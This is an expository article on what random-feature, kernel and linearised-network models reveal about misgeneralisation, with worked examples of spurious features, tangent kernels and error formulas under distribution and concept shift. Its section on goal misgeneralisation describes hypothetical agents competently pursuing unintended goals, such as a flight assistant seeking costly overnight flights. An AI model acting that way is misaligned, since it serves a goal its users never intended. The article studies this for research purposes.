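# What random-feature and kernel models can and cannot show about misgeneralisation in deep networks

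## The solvable models and the failures they are meant to explain

Misgeneralisation occurs when a trained model fits its training data but behaves in an unintended way on other inputs. It has been seen in image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, and nobody can yet derive from first principles when a deep network will misgeneralise. Theorists can do this for some much simpler learners, including random-feature models and kernel methods, and often study them in place of deep networks because a formula gives their predictions from the training data. How much these models explain depends on what goes wrong in the failure and on how much of a real network they preserve.

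### Fitting the data and failing elsewhere

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) retell a well-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf photographs that all had snow in them. The classifier then answered "wolf" for pictures with snow and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

In their general account of misgeneralisation, a learner has a family of functions, one for each setting θ of its parameters, and training selects a setting that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralisation becomes possible when two settings both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training selects depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on the learner's inductive bias, meaning everything apart from the data that makes training favour some functions over others.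 *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that this matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because training data determine behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Infinitely many functions match the data on that range and differ elsewhere, so inductive bias governs what a system does on other inputs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs or labels in training and their distribution in later use. It occurs, for example, when a pneumonia detector is trained on chest X-rays from one group of hospitals and then used at another hospital with different machines and healthier patients.

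The snow in the wolf photographs is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The core feature, which does determine the label, is the animal's appearance. Shah and colleagues give another example, a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to report a malignant lesion when the photograph had a ruler in it. Many researchers write "shortcut" for "spurious", and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the words as near synonyms. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition. Any definition has to compare features with each other, because a ruler is a shortcut only if the lesion is harder to read than the ruler.

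Goal misgeneralisation is the case in which an agent stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. Alice dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. Her true preferences, written as weights on cost, stops and night travel, are (−1, −5, −3). In the training examples the number of stops happens to explain every choice she made, so the weights (1, −5, 2) fit just as well. An assistant with those weights seeks out expensive overnight flights, and it reads timetables and compares prices as ably as ever while doing so. An assistant that froze when faced with a long list of flights would also misgeneralise, but nobody could attribute a goal to it. Nor does the fault lie in a badly chosen objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) keeps goal misspecification,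 where the training objective itself is wrong, apart from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen under a perfect objective. (Its example is a game-playing agent, rewarded only for collecting a coin, that learned to run to the end of the level.)

Alice's assistant misgeneralises even though it has only three weights and no hidden layers. Misgeneralisation can therefore occur without a deep network, which is the main reason to hope that we could learn something about it from simple models.

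### Linear regression and two features that always agree

In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x. Training minimises the summed squared error on the examples plus λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The extra term is ridge regularisation, and λ sets its strength. Since the whole expression is quadratic in w, setting its derivative to zero leaves ordinary linear equations, with the solution

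w = (λI + XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the training inputs, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix.

When there are more weights than examples, many weight settings usually fit the data exactly. As λ shrinks to zero, the formula returns the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same solution without a penalty, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is such a combination. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the general rule that, with squared error and very small steps, a linear model ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting weights. The preference for small weights therefore comes from the training procedure, and is one of the simplest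 examples of inductive bias.

The wolves make a worked example. Give each photograph two numbers. The animal feature is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. The snow feature is +s with snow and −s without, so that s measures how strongly snow shows up in the input compared with the animal. The label is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. In training the two features always agree, and every photograph therefore imposes the same equation:

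w₁ + s·w₂ = 1.

The weights (1, 0) fit the training data exactly using only the animal, and the weights (0, 1/s) do so using only the snow. Every other point on the line through them also has zero training error, and more data of the same kind would not narrow down the choice.

The point on the line nearest to zero is w = (1, s)/(1 + s²). Snow then contributes s·w₂ to the output, a share of

s²/(1 + s²),

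which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 3. The square has a simple origin. A feature s times larger produces a gradient s times larger, so its weight grows s times as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the output s times as far.

The features disagree for a husky standing in snow, which has animal feature −1 and snow feature +s, and the output is (s² − 1)/(s² + 1). At s = 3 the output is 0.8, a fairly confident "wolf". At s = 1 the two contributions cancel and the output is zero. At s = 0.5 it is −0.6, which correctly indicates a husky. The model therefore misclassifies the husky when s is greater than 1, and the training error does not reveal this threshold.

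Adding a single husky in snow to the training set removes the effect of scale in this example. It gives a second equation, −w₁ + s·w₂ = −1, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are (1, 0), for any s. Hermann and colleagues saw something similar in larger experiments. They generated data with a core feature and a shortcut feature, scaled the shortcut up relative to the core (which they call "amplification"), and let the features disagree on some of the examples. Linear models showed little excess reliance on the shortcut compared with an optimal classifier, but networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units did show it. The two-weight regression therefore describes only complete confounding. When the data contain exceptions, scale matters only if the model has a ridge penalty or some nonlinearity.

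### Random features and kernels

A random-feature model performs regression on nonlinear features of the input. The designer draws N weight vectors v₁, …, v_N at random, freezes them, and computes the features σ(v₁·x), …, σ(v_N·x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training fits only the N output weights, by ridge regression. This is a two-layer neural network with a random first layer, as Mei and Montanari point out in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019).

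The output can depend on x in complicated ways, but it is linear in everything that training adjusts, so the regression formula still holds with the matrix of features Φ in place of X. Mei and Montanari later derived the exact test error in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and N all grow in fixed proportion. Their formula reproduces double descent, a pattern also seen in deep networks, in which test error peaks around the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) gives another reason to use the model, which is that its random frozen layer mimics the random initial weights of a real network.

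Some algebra turns the same prediction into a second form:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(λI + K)⁻¹y, with K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

Here φ(x) is the list of features of x, the matrix K holds the similarity of every pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the similarity of the new input to each training input. This is kernel ridge regression, which depends on the features only through their inner products, so the number of features can be infinite. As the number of random features grows, with suitable normalisation, the similarity approaches a fixed function of the two inputs. In the infinite limit, the random-feature model becomes kernel ridge regression with that function as its kernel.

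Every prediction is now a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, under a measure of similarity that was in place before any label arrived. For the wolves the kernel is just x·x′. The similarity of a wolf in snow to itself is 1 + s², and its similarity to a husky in snow is s² − 1. Their ratio is the output found above. At s = 3, then, the learner outputs "wolf" for the husky because its kernel places the picture close to the wolf pictures and far from the husky pictures. It would be hard to ask for a more complete explanation of a misgeneralisation, and for a deep network nobody can usually give one. (To do the same for a whole dataset, theorists split the kernel into eigenmodes, independent patterns of which those with large eigenvalues need fewer examples.)

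### The tangent kernel

The link to networks whose hidden layers do train is a first-order Taylor expansion. Write θ₀ for the initial weights. For weights θ close by,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. All the nonlinearity sits in the gradient at θ₀, which training leaves alone. What remains is linear in the displacement θ − θ₀, and this makes it one more linear regression, with the gradient as its feature vector. The kernel that belongs to these features is the neural tangent kernel:

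K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

A small gradient step that reduces the error on x′ also changes the output on x, in proportion to the kernel value K(x, x′).

Misiakiewicz and Montanari split the gradient of a two-layer network into two blocks. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the random features σ(v·x). The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights add terms of the form σ′(v·x)x, where σ′ is the derivative of σ. A random-feature model is therefore the linearised network without the hidden-weight block.

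A Taylor expansion is accurate only near its starting point, so it describes training only if the weights stay close enough to their initial values. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that they do in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In an ordinary network, the tangent kernel is random at the start and changes as the weights change. In the infinite-width limit, it depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays fixed throughout training. Under squared error, the output then follows a linear differential equation with an explicit solution. The network can still learn because there are so many hidden units that their combined effect on the output does not shrink with width, even though the change in each unit does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep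 Learning* that, in the linearised case, small-step gradient descent on squared error ends at kernel ridge regression with the tangent kernel.

### Two regimes and the factor α

In the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, the tangent kernel barely changes during training. In the feature-learning regime, or rich training, the network's internal representations change to suit the task. Simon and colleagues note that people dispute exactly what feature learning is, but everyone agrees that it at least requires the hidden activations on a given input to change, which they do not in the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied. According to *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a kernel model learns how to weight a fixed set of features, while a deep network also adapts the features.

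Width alone does not decide the regime. An infinitely wide network learns features after all if its final layer shrinks in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced laziness to scale, and showed that a large output multiplier α makes almost any model lazy. In practice the experimenter trains

f_α(x) = α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]

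and divides the learning rate by α².

To move the scaled output by one unit, the original output has to move by only 1/α, so the weights travel a distance of order 1/α. The error of the Taylor expansion grows with the square of that distance, so it is of order 1/α². Scaling the output by α also scales this error, so the gap between the network and its linearisation is of order 1/α, which vanishes as α grows. Subtracting the initial output matters because α would otherwise magnify that random output, and the weights would have to travel a long way to undo it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains that dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the initial speed of learning the same at every α. Without this division, the learning rate is too large for runs with large α, and runs with small α take too long to train.

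Simon and colleagues reproduce a small demonstration in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. At α = 0.1, the hidden weights grow and line up with the three directions that the smaller network uses. At α = 30, they hardly move, although the training loss still falls. The same α can have different effects in different networks, so careful experimenters measure its effect in each one. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, track the share of ReLU units that keep their on or off status, and how similar the tangent kernel and the last hidden representation each remain to their initial versions. In their runs of an 18-layer image network, all three measures stayed near 1 (no change) at α = 100 and declined steadily at α = 1, which is ordinary training.

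For many networks, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) use this to solve one small network at every scale of initial weights. The network is linear in its inputs, but the effective weight on each input is u² − v², and training adjusts u and v. With large initial values, gradient descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared effective weights, as in the kernel regime. As the initial values shrink towards zero, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute effective weights, a bias that no kernel has.

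The wolf example has a different solution under the ℓ₁ norm, where the task is to minimise |w₁| + |w₂| subject to w₁ + s·w₂ = 1. A unit of weight adds the same amount to the norm on either feature but produces more output on the larger one, so the larger feature gets all the weight. The two features can share the weight only when s = 1, because they are then interchangeable.

| s | Snow's share, kernel regime | Output on a husky in snow | Snow's share, rich limit | Output on a husky in snow |
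|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The change between the two extremes is gradual. At s = 3, Woodworth and colleagues' formula gives snow a share of 0.90 when the initial values are 1, 0.97 when they are 0.1, and more than 0.99 when they are 0.01.

### What would count as an explanation

The output has the same sign in both regimes in every row of the table, so counting misclassified huskies would not show any difference between the kernel model and the feature-learning network. But the kernel model divides the output between the features in proportion to their squared sizes, while the network in its rich limit uses only the strongest input. A small change to the photographs can therefore make their signs differ. Suppose the animal appears in nine separate inputs of strength 1 and the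 snow in one input of strength 2. The squares sum to nine for the animal and four for the snow, so the kernel learner classifies the husky in snow correctly, with an output of about −0.38. The rich limit puts all its weight on the snow input and outputs +1, which is wrong. If the roles are swapped, with snow in the nine weak inputs and the animal in the strong one, the kernel learner misclassifies the husky and the rich limit classifies it correctly.

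That contrast depends on a network that gives each input its own weights. In a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, nine equal copies of an input, each of strength 1, act just like one input of strength 3. The lesson about evidence holds in that case too. For each comparison between a solvable model and a deep network, we need to ask whether both show the same failure for the same reason. If only the failure matches, a remedy worked out on the solvable model, such as cropping the background so that snow fills fewer pixels, may not help the network.

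Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and they thought lazy training was unlikely to be behind the successes of deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining feature learning.

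Other evidence is more favourable to kernels. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, trained networks and their linearised versions on the same images under a graded series of artificial labellings. The order of difficulty was the same for both, but their accuracies were far apart. When the labels came from the eigenmodes of the tangent kernel, the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks. On another series, where a linear boundary separated the classes, the networks were much more accurate. A kernel might therefore correctly rank spurious features by how easily a network will pick them up, yet be badly wrong about how far the network will rely on them.

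## Exact error formulas for kernel learners under distribution shift

With only two weights, we could work out the wolf classifier's mistake from a single ratio of similarities. A real training set has thousands of examples, and a kernel learner's predictions depend on all of them. We can still calculate its average error, even on test inputs from a different distribution, by splitting the kernel into eigenmodes.

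### How much of each eigenmode the learner picks up

An eigenmode of the kernel K is a function ψᵢ(x) for which the average of K(x, x′)ψᵢ(x′) over the training distribution of x′ is ηᵢψᵢ(x). The number ηᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. Over that distribution, each mode has a mean square of 1 and the product of two different modes averages to zero. We can write the target, which is the function that generates the labels, as a sum of modes Σᵢ aᵢψᵢ(x) with coefficients aᵢ.

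Suppose the P training examples represented the distribution perfectly, so that products of different modes also averaged to zero over the sample. Kernel ridge regression would then fit each mode separately. Giving mode i a coefficient b adds P(aᵢ − b)² to the squared error and λb²/ηᵢ to the penalty. The penalty is divided by ηᵢ because a mode with a smaller eigenvalue needs larger weights to produce the same output. The sum of the two terms is smallest at b = aᵢ·Pηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + λ).

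Real samples are less tidy. Different modes correlate by chance on a finite set of examples, so the parts of the target that the learner has not picked up disturb its estimates of the other parts. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average effect with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. It amounts to replacing λ with a larger number κ. Averaged over training sets of size P, the learner picks up the fraction

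gᵢ = Pηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ)

of mode i, where κ solves

κ = λ + Σᵢ ηᵢ(1 − gᵢ).

The effective ridge κ is thus the actual ridge plus the eigenvalues of whatever remains unlearned. The learner has learned half of mode i once P reaches κ/ηᵢ, so it learns modes with large eigenvalues first. This ordering, known as spectral bias, explains why a kernel in the 2020 experiments needed fewer examples to tell handwritten 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs, but the labels for 0 and 1 lay mostly in the leading modes.

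### The overlap matrix

A shift in the test distribution changes how much the unlearned parts contribute to the test error, but it cannot change the fractions gᵢ, because training uses no test inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) describes this effect with an overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of ψᵢ(x)ψⱼ(x) over the test distribution. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry of 4 means the mode's mean square is four times as large on test inputs as on training inputs. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means two modes vary together on test inputs although they did not in training.

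Write rᵢ = (1 − gᵢ)aᵢ for the unlearned remainder of mode i. The average predictor misses the target by Σᵢ rᵢψᵢ(x). Squaring this and averaging over the test distribution gives Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ, the error that is common to all training sets. Individual training sets also produce predictors that scatter around the average one, which adds a variance term. The expected squared error on the test distribution is

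E = Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ + [γ′/(1 − γ)]·(ε² + Σᵢ rᵢ²).

Here ε² is the variance of the noise in the training labels, γ = (1/P)Σᵢ gᵢ², and γ′ = (1/P)Σᵢ Oᵢᵢgᵢ² is the same sum with each mode weighted by its mean square at test time. The remainders appear next to ε² because, on a finite sample, an unlearned part of the target disturbs the fit just as label noise does.

The derivation uses the replica method, which is not fully rigorous, and treats a sum over many modes as a Gaussian variable. The formula still closely matched average learning curves in simulations, even with only a few examples.

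### A worked case with two modes

In an example with two modes, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, both target coefficients are 1, and there is no label noise, with P = 10 training samples and a ridge of λ = 0.9. If κ = 1, the learned fractions are 10/11 and 0.1/1.1 = 1/11. The eigenvalues, weighted by their unlearned fractions, then add 1 × 1/11 + 0.01 × 10/11 = 0.1 to the ridge. This gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so κ = 1 is the solution.

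The remainders are 1/11 and 10/11. Without a shift, the first term of the error is (1 + 100)/121 ≈ 0.835. With γ ≈ 0.083, the variance term is about 0.076, and the total is 0.91. If the second mode has four times its former mean square at test time, so that O = diag(1, 4), the first term becomes (1 + 400)/121 ≈ 3.314, the variance term rises only slightly, to 0.078, and the total is 3.39. Some of this increase occurs because the target is larger on the new inputs, with a mean square of 5 instead of 2. As a share of the target's mean square, the error rises from 46% to 68%.

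If the second mode instead shrinks at test time, with O = diag(1, 1/4), the error falls to 0.29, less than a third of its value on the training distribution.

Squared errors do not show which way a prediction goes wrong. Consider a test input with ψ₁ = 1 and ψ₂ = −2, which is a typical size for the second mode after the harmful shift. The target there is 1 − 2 = −1. The average predictor gives 10/11 − 2/11 ≈ 0.73, which has the wrong sign and is not close to zero. It relies on the mode it has picked up and nearly ignores the one that should have outweighed it. More examples correct this:

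| Examples P | Learned fraction of mode 2 | Error, no shift | Error, O = diag(1, 4) | Average output where the target is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 3.39 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.007 | 0.027 | −0.84 |

At P = 10 this learner does badly even before the shift, so it is a poor example of misgeneralisation. A smaller second coefficient, a₂ = 0.1, gives a better example. The error on the training distribution is then 0.018, under 2% of the target's mean square, so a validation set from that distribution would give little cause for concern. If the second mode's mean square then grows a hundredfold, the error rises to 0.84, or 42% of the target's new mean square. The error rises because the learner fitted the second mode poorly, which had little effect on the training error.

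### The test on handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the 2021 formula on 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew training examples uniformly from these images, then adjusted each image's probability in the test distribution by gradient descent to minimise the error the formula predicted. They also used gradient ascent to find a harmful test distribution, one that raised the predicted error. Images with a high probability in one test distribution tended to have a low probability in the other.

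Canatar and colleagues then trained a depth-3 ReLU network with 2,000 hidden units per layer, and separately ran regression with its tangent kernel. Over 35 random trials, the errors of both followed the predicted curves. Error was lower on the helpful test distribution than on the training distribution, and higher on the harmful one. They also fixed a uniform test distribution and optimised the training distribution for a training set of 30 examples. The optimised distribution favoured typical-looking digits near the centre of each class and gave a lower error than uniform sampling. But a distribution optimised for a small training set could do worse than others when there were more examples.

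This is good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence about ordinary deep networks. The network's width and initialisation made it behave much like its tangent kernel, and the theory applies to networks only in that regime. The shift changed how often each image appeared, but it was mild in that every test image came from the pool that supplied the training data, so the experiment included no unseen combinations of features. Computing O also requires the test distribution, so the formula can be used to explain a failure on known inputs but not to predict one on inputs that nobody has thought of.

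### What more data cannot repair

The errors in the table shrink because both eigenvalues are above zero. If ηᵢ = 0, the learned fraction of the corresponding part of the target is zero for every P. This can happen when the training inputs never vary in some direction, or when the kernel cannot express part of the target.

Canatar and colleagues solved a linear regression example of missing variation, in which the training inputs vary in only some of the directions on which the target depends, while the test inputs vary in all of them. With any number of training examples, the error is at least the test variance times the sum of the squared target coefficients in the missing directions. The wolf example has this structure because all the training photographs lie on one line in input space and a husky in snow lies off it. At s = 3, the squared error on the husky is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24 after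 two training photographs, and adding more does not change it.

Narrow training data can still give a lower error when examples are scarce. In a simulation with 120 input directions, the target depended on 60 of them and had most of its weight in 40 of those. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only in those 40 directions gave a lower error than inputs that varied in all 60, because the learner had fewer directions to estimate. With more examples, the broader data gave the lower error, because only it allowed the error to reach zero.

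Errors look different when the kernel cannot express part of the target, as when a linear kernel is fitted to a target with a curved part. The 2020 analysis by Canatar and colleagues found that the part it cannot express acts like extra label noise, and that adding data can increase the error for a while. Ordinary validation can detect this problem because it also causes errors on fresh examples from the training distribution. Missing variation causes no such errors, so only inputs from outside the training distribution can reveal it.

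### Covariate shift and the size of the model

The formulas so far describe a kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many random features, so we need a finite number to study the effect of model size. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) calculated the exact error of random-feature models under covariate shift, where the input distribution changes but the rule from inputs to labels does not. The inputs are Gaussian, with different covariances in training and testing, and the labels are a random linear function of the inputs plus noise. The number of examples P, the number of random features N and the input dimension all grow in proportion. In this limit, the model can learn only linear functions, even though its features are nonlinear.

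Tripuraneni and colleagues measure a shift by the ratio of test variance to training variance in each direction. For a linear kernel, these ratios are the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix. They call a shift hard if the ratio is larger in directions with small training variance, provided that the overall scale does not shrink, and easy in the opposite case. The shift diag(1, 4) in the worked case is hard. They proved that a harder shift never reduces the error when training and test inputs have the same overall scale and the label noise is not too large. Many shifts cannot be ranked this way because they help in some directions and hurt in others. Which of two such shifts gives the larger error can depend on the number of features or on the nonlinearity.

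For models with more random features than examples and no ridge penalty, their error formula has a simple form:

E = A + B·P/(N − P).

A and B depend on the test distribution but not on N. The second term equals B when there are twice as many features as examples, and B/10 when there are eleven times as many, so a larger model has a lower error on the shifted data. For a hard shift at fixed scale, the gap between the shifted and unshifted errors also narrows as N grows.

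However, extra features cannot reduce the error below A, because in this regime the average predictor's error does not depend on N. They only reduce the scatter around that predictor. A model that relies on the wrong direction on average will still do so at any width. The 2024 paper *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* reached a similar result for linear models. It separated a few high-variance signal directions from a long tail of low-variance ones, and found that extra parameters protected against shifts in the tail but did not affect robustness to shifts in the signal.

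The same formula explains a regularity in real image classifiers. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers that scored 1 percentage point higher on the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, tended to score about 1.7 points higher on a second, naturally shifted test set. In the random-feature model, both errors contain the same factor P/(N − P), so as N varies, one error is an exact linear function of the other, with a slope equal to the ratio of the two values of B. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, again at fixed scale. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this with published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a slope above 1 for greyscale versions of the images and below 1 for images on which human annotators agreed strongly.

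The resemblance is striking but loose, because the theory varies the width of a single model and measures squared error, while the ImageNet plots compare the accuracy of many different classifiers. The relationship in the random-feature model is also far from linear when there are fewer features than examples. Another mechanism might produce the same line in deep networks, and we could not identify the mechanism from the slope alone.

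In the limit of infinitely many features, and with equal scales, the ridge penalty λ that minimises error on the training distribution also minimises it on every shifted distribution, so tuning λ for the shift does not reduce error further. But when a model has fewer features than examples, the best λ for a hard shift is much larger than the best λ for the training distribution.

### When the rule for the labels changes

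In all of these results, the correct answer for a given input is the same before and after the shift. The results therefore don't cover cases such as a hidden cause that links an input to the label in one population but not in another. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random-feature models in financial forecasting, found only two earlier articles on random-feature regression out of distribution. It argued that changes in the relation between inputs and labels matter at least as much as covariate shift.

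Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, solved ridge regression for this kind of change, which they call concept shift. In training, the labels follow a linear rule with coefficient vector β. At test time they follow another rule, β̃. Let c be the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ the angle between them. When all inputs have equal variance and the ridge is the best one for the training distribution, the error works out to

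‖β‖²·[c² + s(1 − 2c·cos θ)],

where s is the fraction of β that the average predictor has learned, which rises from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data. The sign of the bracketed factor after s decides everything. If c·cos θ is above 1/2, more data reduce the test error. If it is below 1/2, every additional example increases it. For a rule that keeps its length and only rotates, the threshold is an angle of 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect and the others lose it entirely, more data are harmful once fewer than half the features survive. The amount of label noise does not affect the threshold.

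When inputs have unequal variances, a kernel learner again learns its modes in order. It learns low-variance features late, so if the rule for those features changes between training and test, the test error can fall and then rise. The error can instead rise and then fall if the rule changes for high-variance features. A well-chosen ridge has already removed double descent here, so double descent does not explain either pattern.

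For their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on about a million linear regression tasks in 32 dimensions. Each prompt contained example inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. The network had to infer the rule from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. At test time, the examples followed one rule and the correct answer for the new input followed another. The network's error closely tracked the ridge formula, with prompt length in place of the number of training examples. Under a strong concept shift, longer prompts made the answers worse.

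The theory describes the procedure the trained network carries out on a prompt, not how training produced it. Pretraining also affected the procedure. On inputs with unequal variances, a transformer pretrained on such inputs behaved like ridge regression with a penalty adapted to them. One pretrained on inputs with equal variances had much larger error peaks than ordinary ridge regression would have. Nguyen and colleagues also trained logistic regression on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, then shuffled the low-variance components among the test images. When few components remained informative, more training data lowered test accuracy. This result extends the finding to real images and to classification, though still with a linear model.

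### Pretraining on one set of tasks and testing on another

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of pretraining itself for a simplified attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt. The simplified layer omits the softmax, the usual nonlinear step in attention, and a few terms that contribute little, so its prediction is linear in a single trainable matrix. This matrix multiplies fixed quantities computed from the prompt, such as the average product of each example's input and output. Pretraining is therefore ridge regression on fixed features again, with whole prompts as the training examples.

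The pretraining tasks are linear rules drawn with covariance C_train, and the test tasks are linear rules drawn with covariance C_test. The part of the error that depends on how well the two covariances match is tr(C_test·M)/d, where d is the input dimension, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and M is a matrix that depends on the pretraining tasks and the amount of data. M has the same principal directions as C_train but ranks them in the opposite order, so the error is greatest for test tasks in directions that were rare in pretraining. This reversed order is proved only when pretraining prompts are plentiful, but numerical checks support it in other cases. C_test plays the same role here as the overlap matrix did for the kernel, and M plays the role of the unlearned remainders.

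Letey and colleagues tested whether this quantity also predicts the errors of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and ordinary nonlinear layers. Across many test distributions, its rank correlation with the network's error was 0.99. A cruder measure that replaces M with the inverse of C_train reached 0.96, while a standard index of similarity between the two covariances reached only 0.39. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from penalising directions that were rare in pretraining. Rank correlation measures only order, so even with a perfect correlation, the network's errors could be very different in size from the predicted ones.

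In the solvable model, when pretraining includes few distinct tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can give a lower test error than matching them to the test tasks, because the layer learns those directions well instead of learning many poorly. This advantage fades as the number of distinct tasks grows, and too much concentration is harmful. Adding more distinct pretraining tasks can also steadily increase the error on test tasks that are poorly aligned with pretraining.

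## How solvable models account for reliance on spurious features

The error formulas for shifted inputs combine everything a learner has failed to learn, so they do not isolate how much it relies on a particular feature, such as the snow behind a wolf. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, defined a measure of this reliance and found a formula for it in linear regression.

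### Changing the object and keeping the background

Their measure works like a simple test. Take a photograph of a boat on blue water, put a truck in place of the boat, and see whether the output still leans towards "boat". Write x for the core part of an input (the boat), z for the spurious part (the water) and y for the label. Then

C = Cov(f(x̃, z), y),

where x̃ is the core part of an unrelated example. The truck carries no information about the original label, so any covariance must come from the water. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

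If C is positive, the model must make some error on these recombined inputs. When outputs and targets have mean zero and mean square 1, the squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This minimum is 0.04 at C = 0.2 and 0.8 at C = 0.8.

In the version they solved, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is β·(x, z) plus noise, where the weight vector β is zero on every spurious input. The background therefore tells us nothing about the label that the object does not. Without a ridge penalty, the fitted weights are

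w = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε,

where ε is the label noise. The first term puts no weight on the spurious inputs and the second averages to zero, so the expected value of C is exactly zero. This requires XᵀX to be invertible, which for Gaussian inputs takes at least as many examples as weights. With far more examples than weights, C is also close to zero for almost every individual training set. The original wolf photographs do not meet the condition because snow and animal always agree in them.

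### What a ridge penalty does

With a ridge penalty, the average weights become (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and

C ≈ βᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ΠΣβ.

The matrix Π keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the others to zero. The number τ solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/P)·tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ].

τ is the effective ridge κ from the kernel formulas divided by P, because Bombari and Mondelli average the squared error over the P examples instead of summing it. Their λ is likewise the earlier λ divided by P. They proved that the gap between C and this formula vanishes, with high probability, as the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion.

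Two variables are enough to show the effect. Give the core and spurious features variance 1 and correlation a, and let the label depend on the core feature with weight 1. The formula reduces to

C = a²τ/((1 + τ)² − a²).

For a = 0.8, C is about 0.11 at τ = 0.1 and 0.20 at τ = 0.5. This calculation takes τ as given, whereas in the theorem τ follows from λ, the covariance and the number of examples.

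The eigenmodes here are the sum and the difference of the two features, with eigenvalues 1 + a = 1.8 and 1 − a = 0.2. The target is half the sum plus half the difference, which cancels the spurious feature. But the learner learns only a fraction η/(η + τ) of a mode with eigenvalue η. At τ = 0.1, it learns 95% of the sum and 67% of the difference, so the cancellation is incomplete. The spurious feature's weight is half the gap between these fractions, about 0.14, and multiplying by the correlation of 0.8 gives C = 0.11. Spurious reliance is therefore a case of spectral bias, because the learner learns the pattern in which the features agree more easily than the one in which they disagree.

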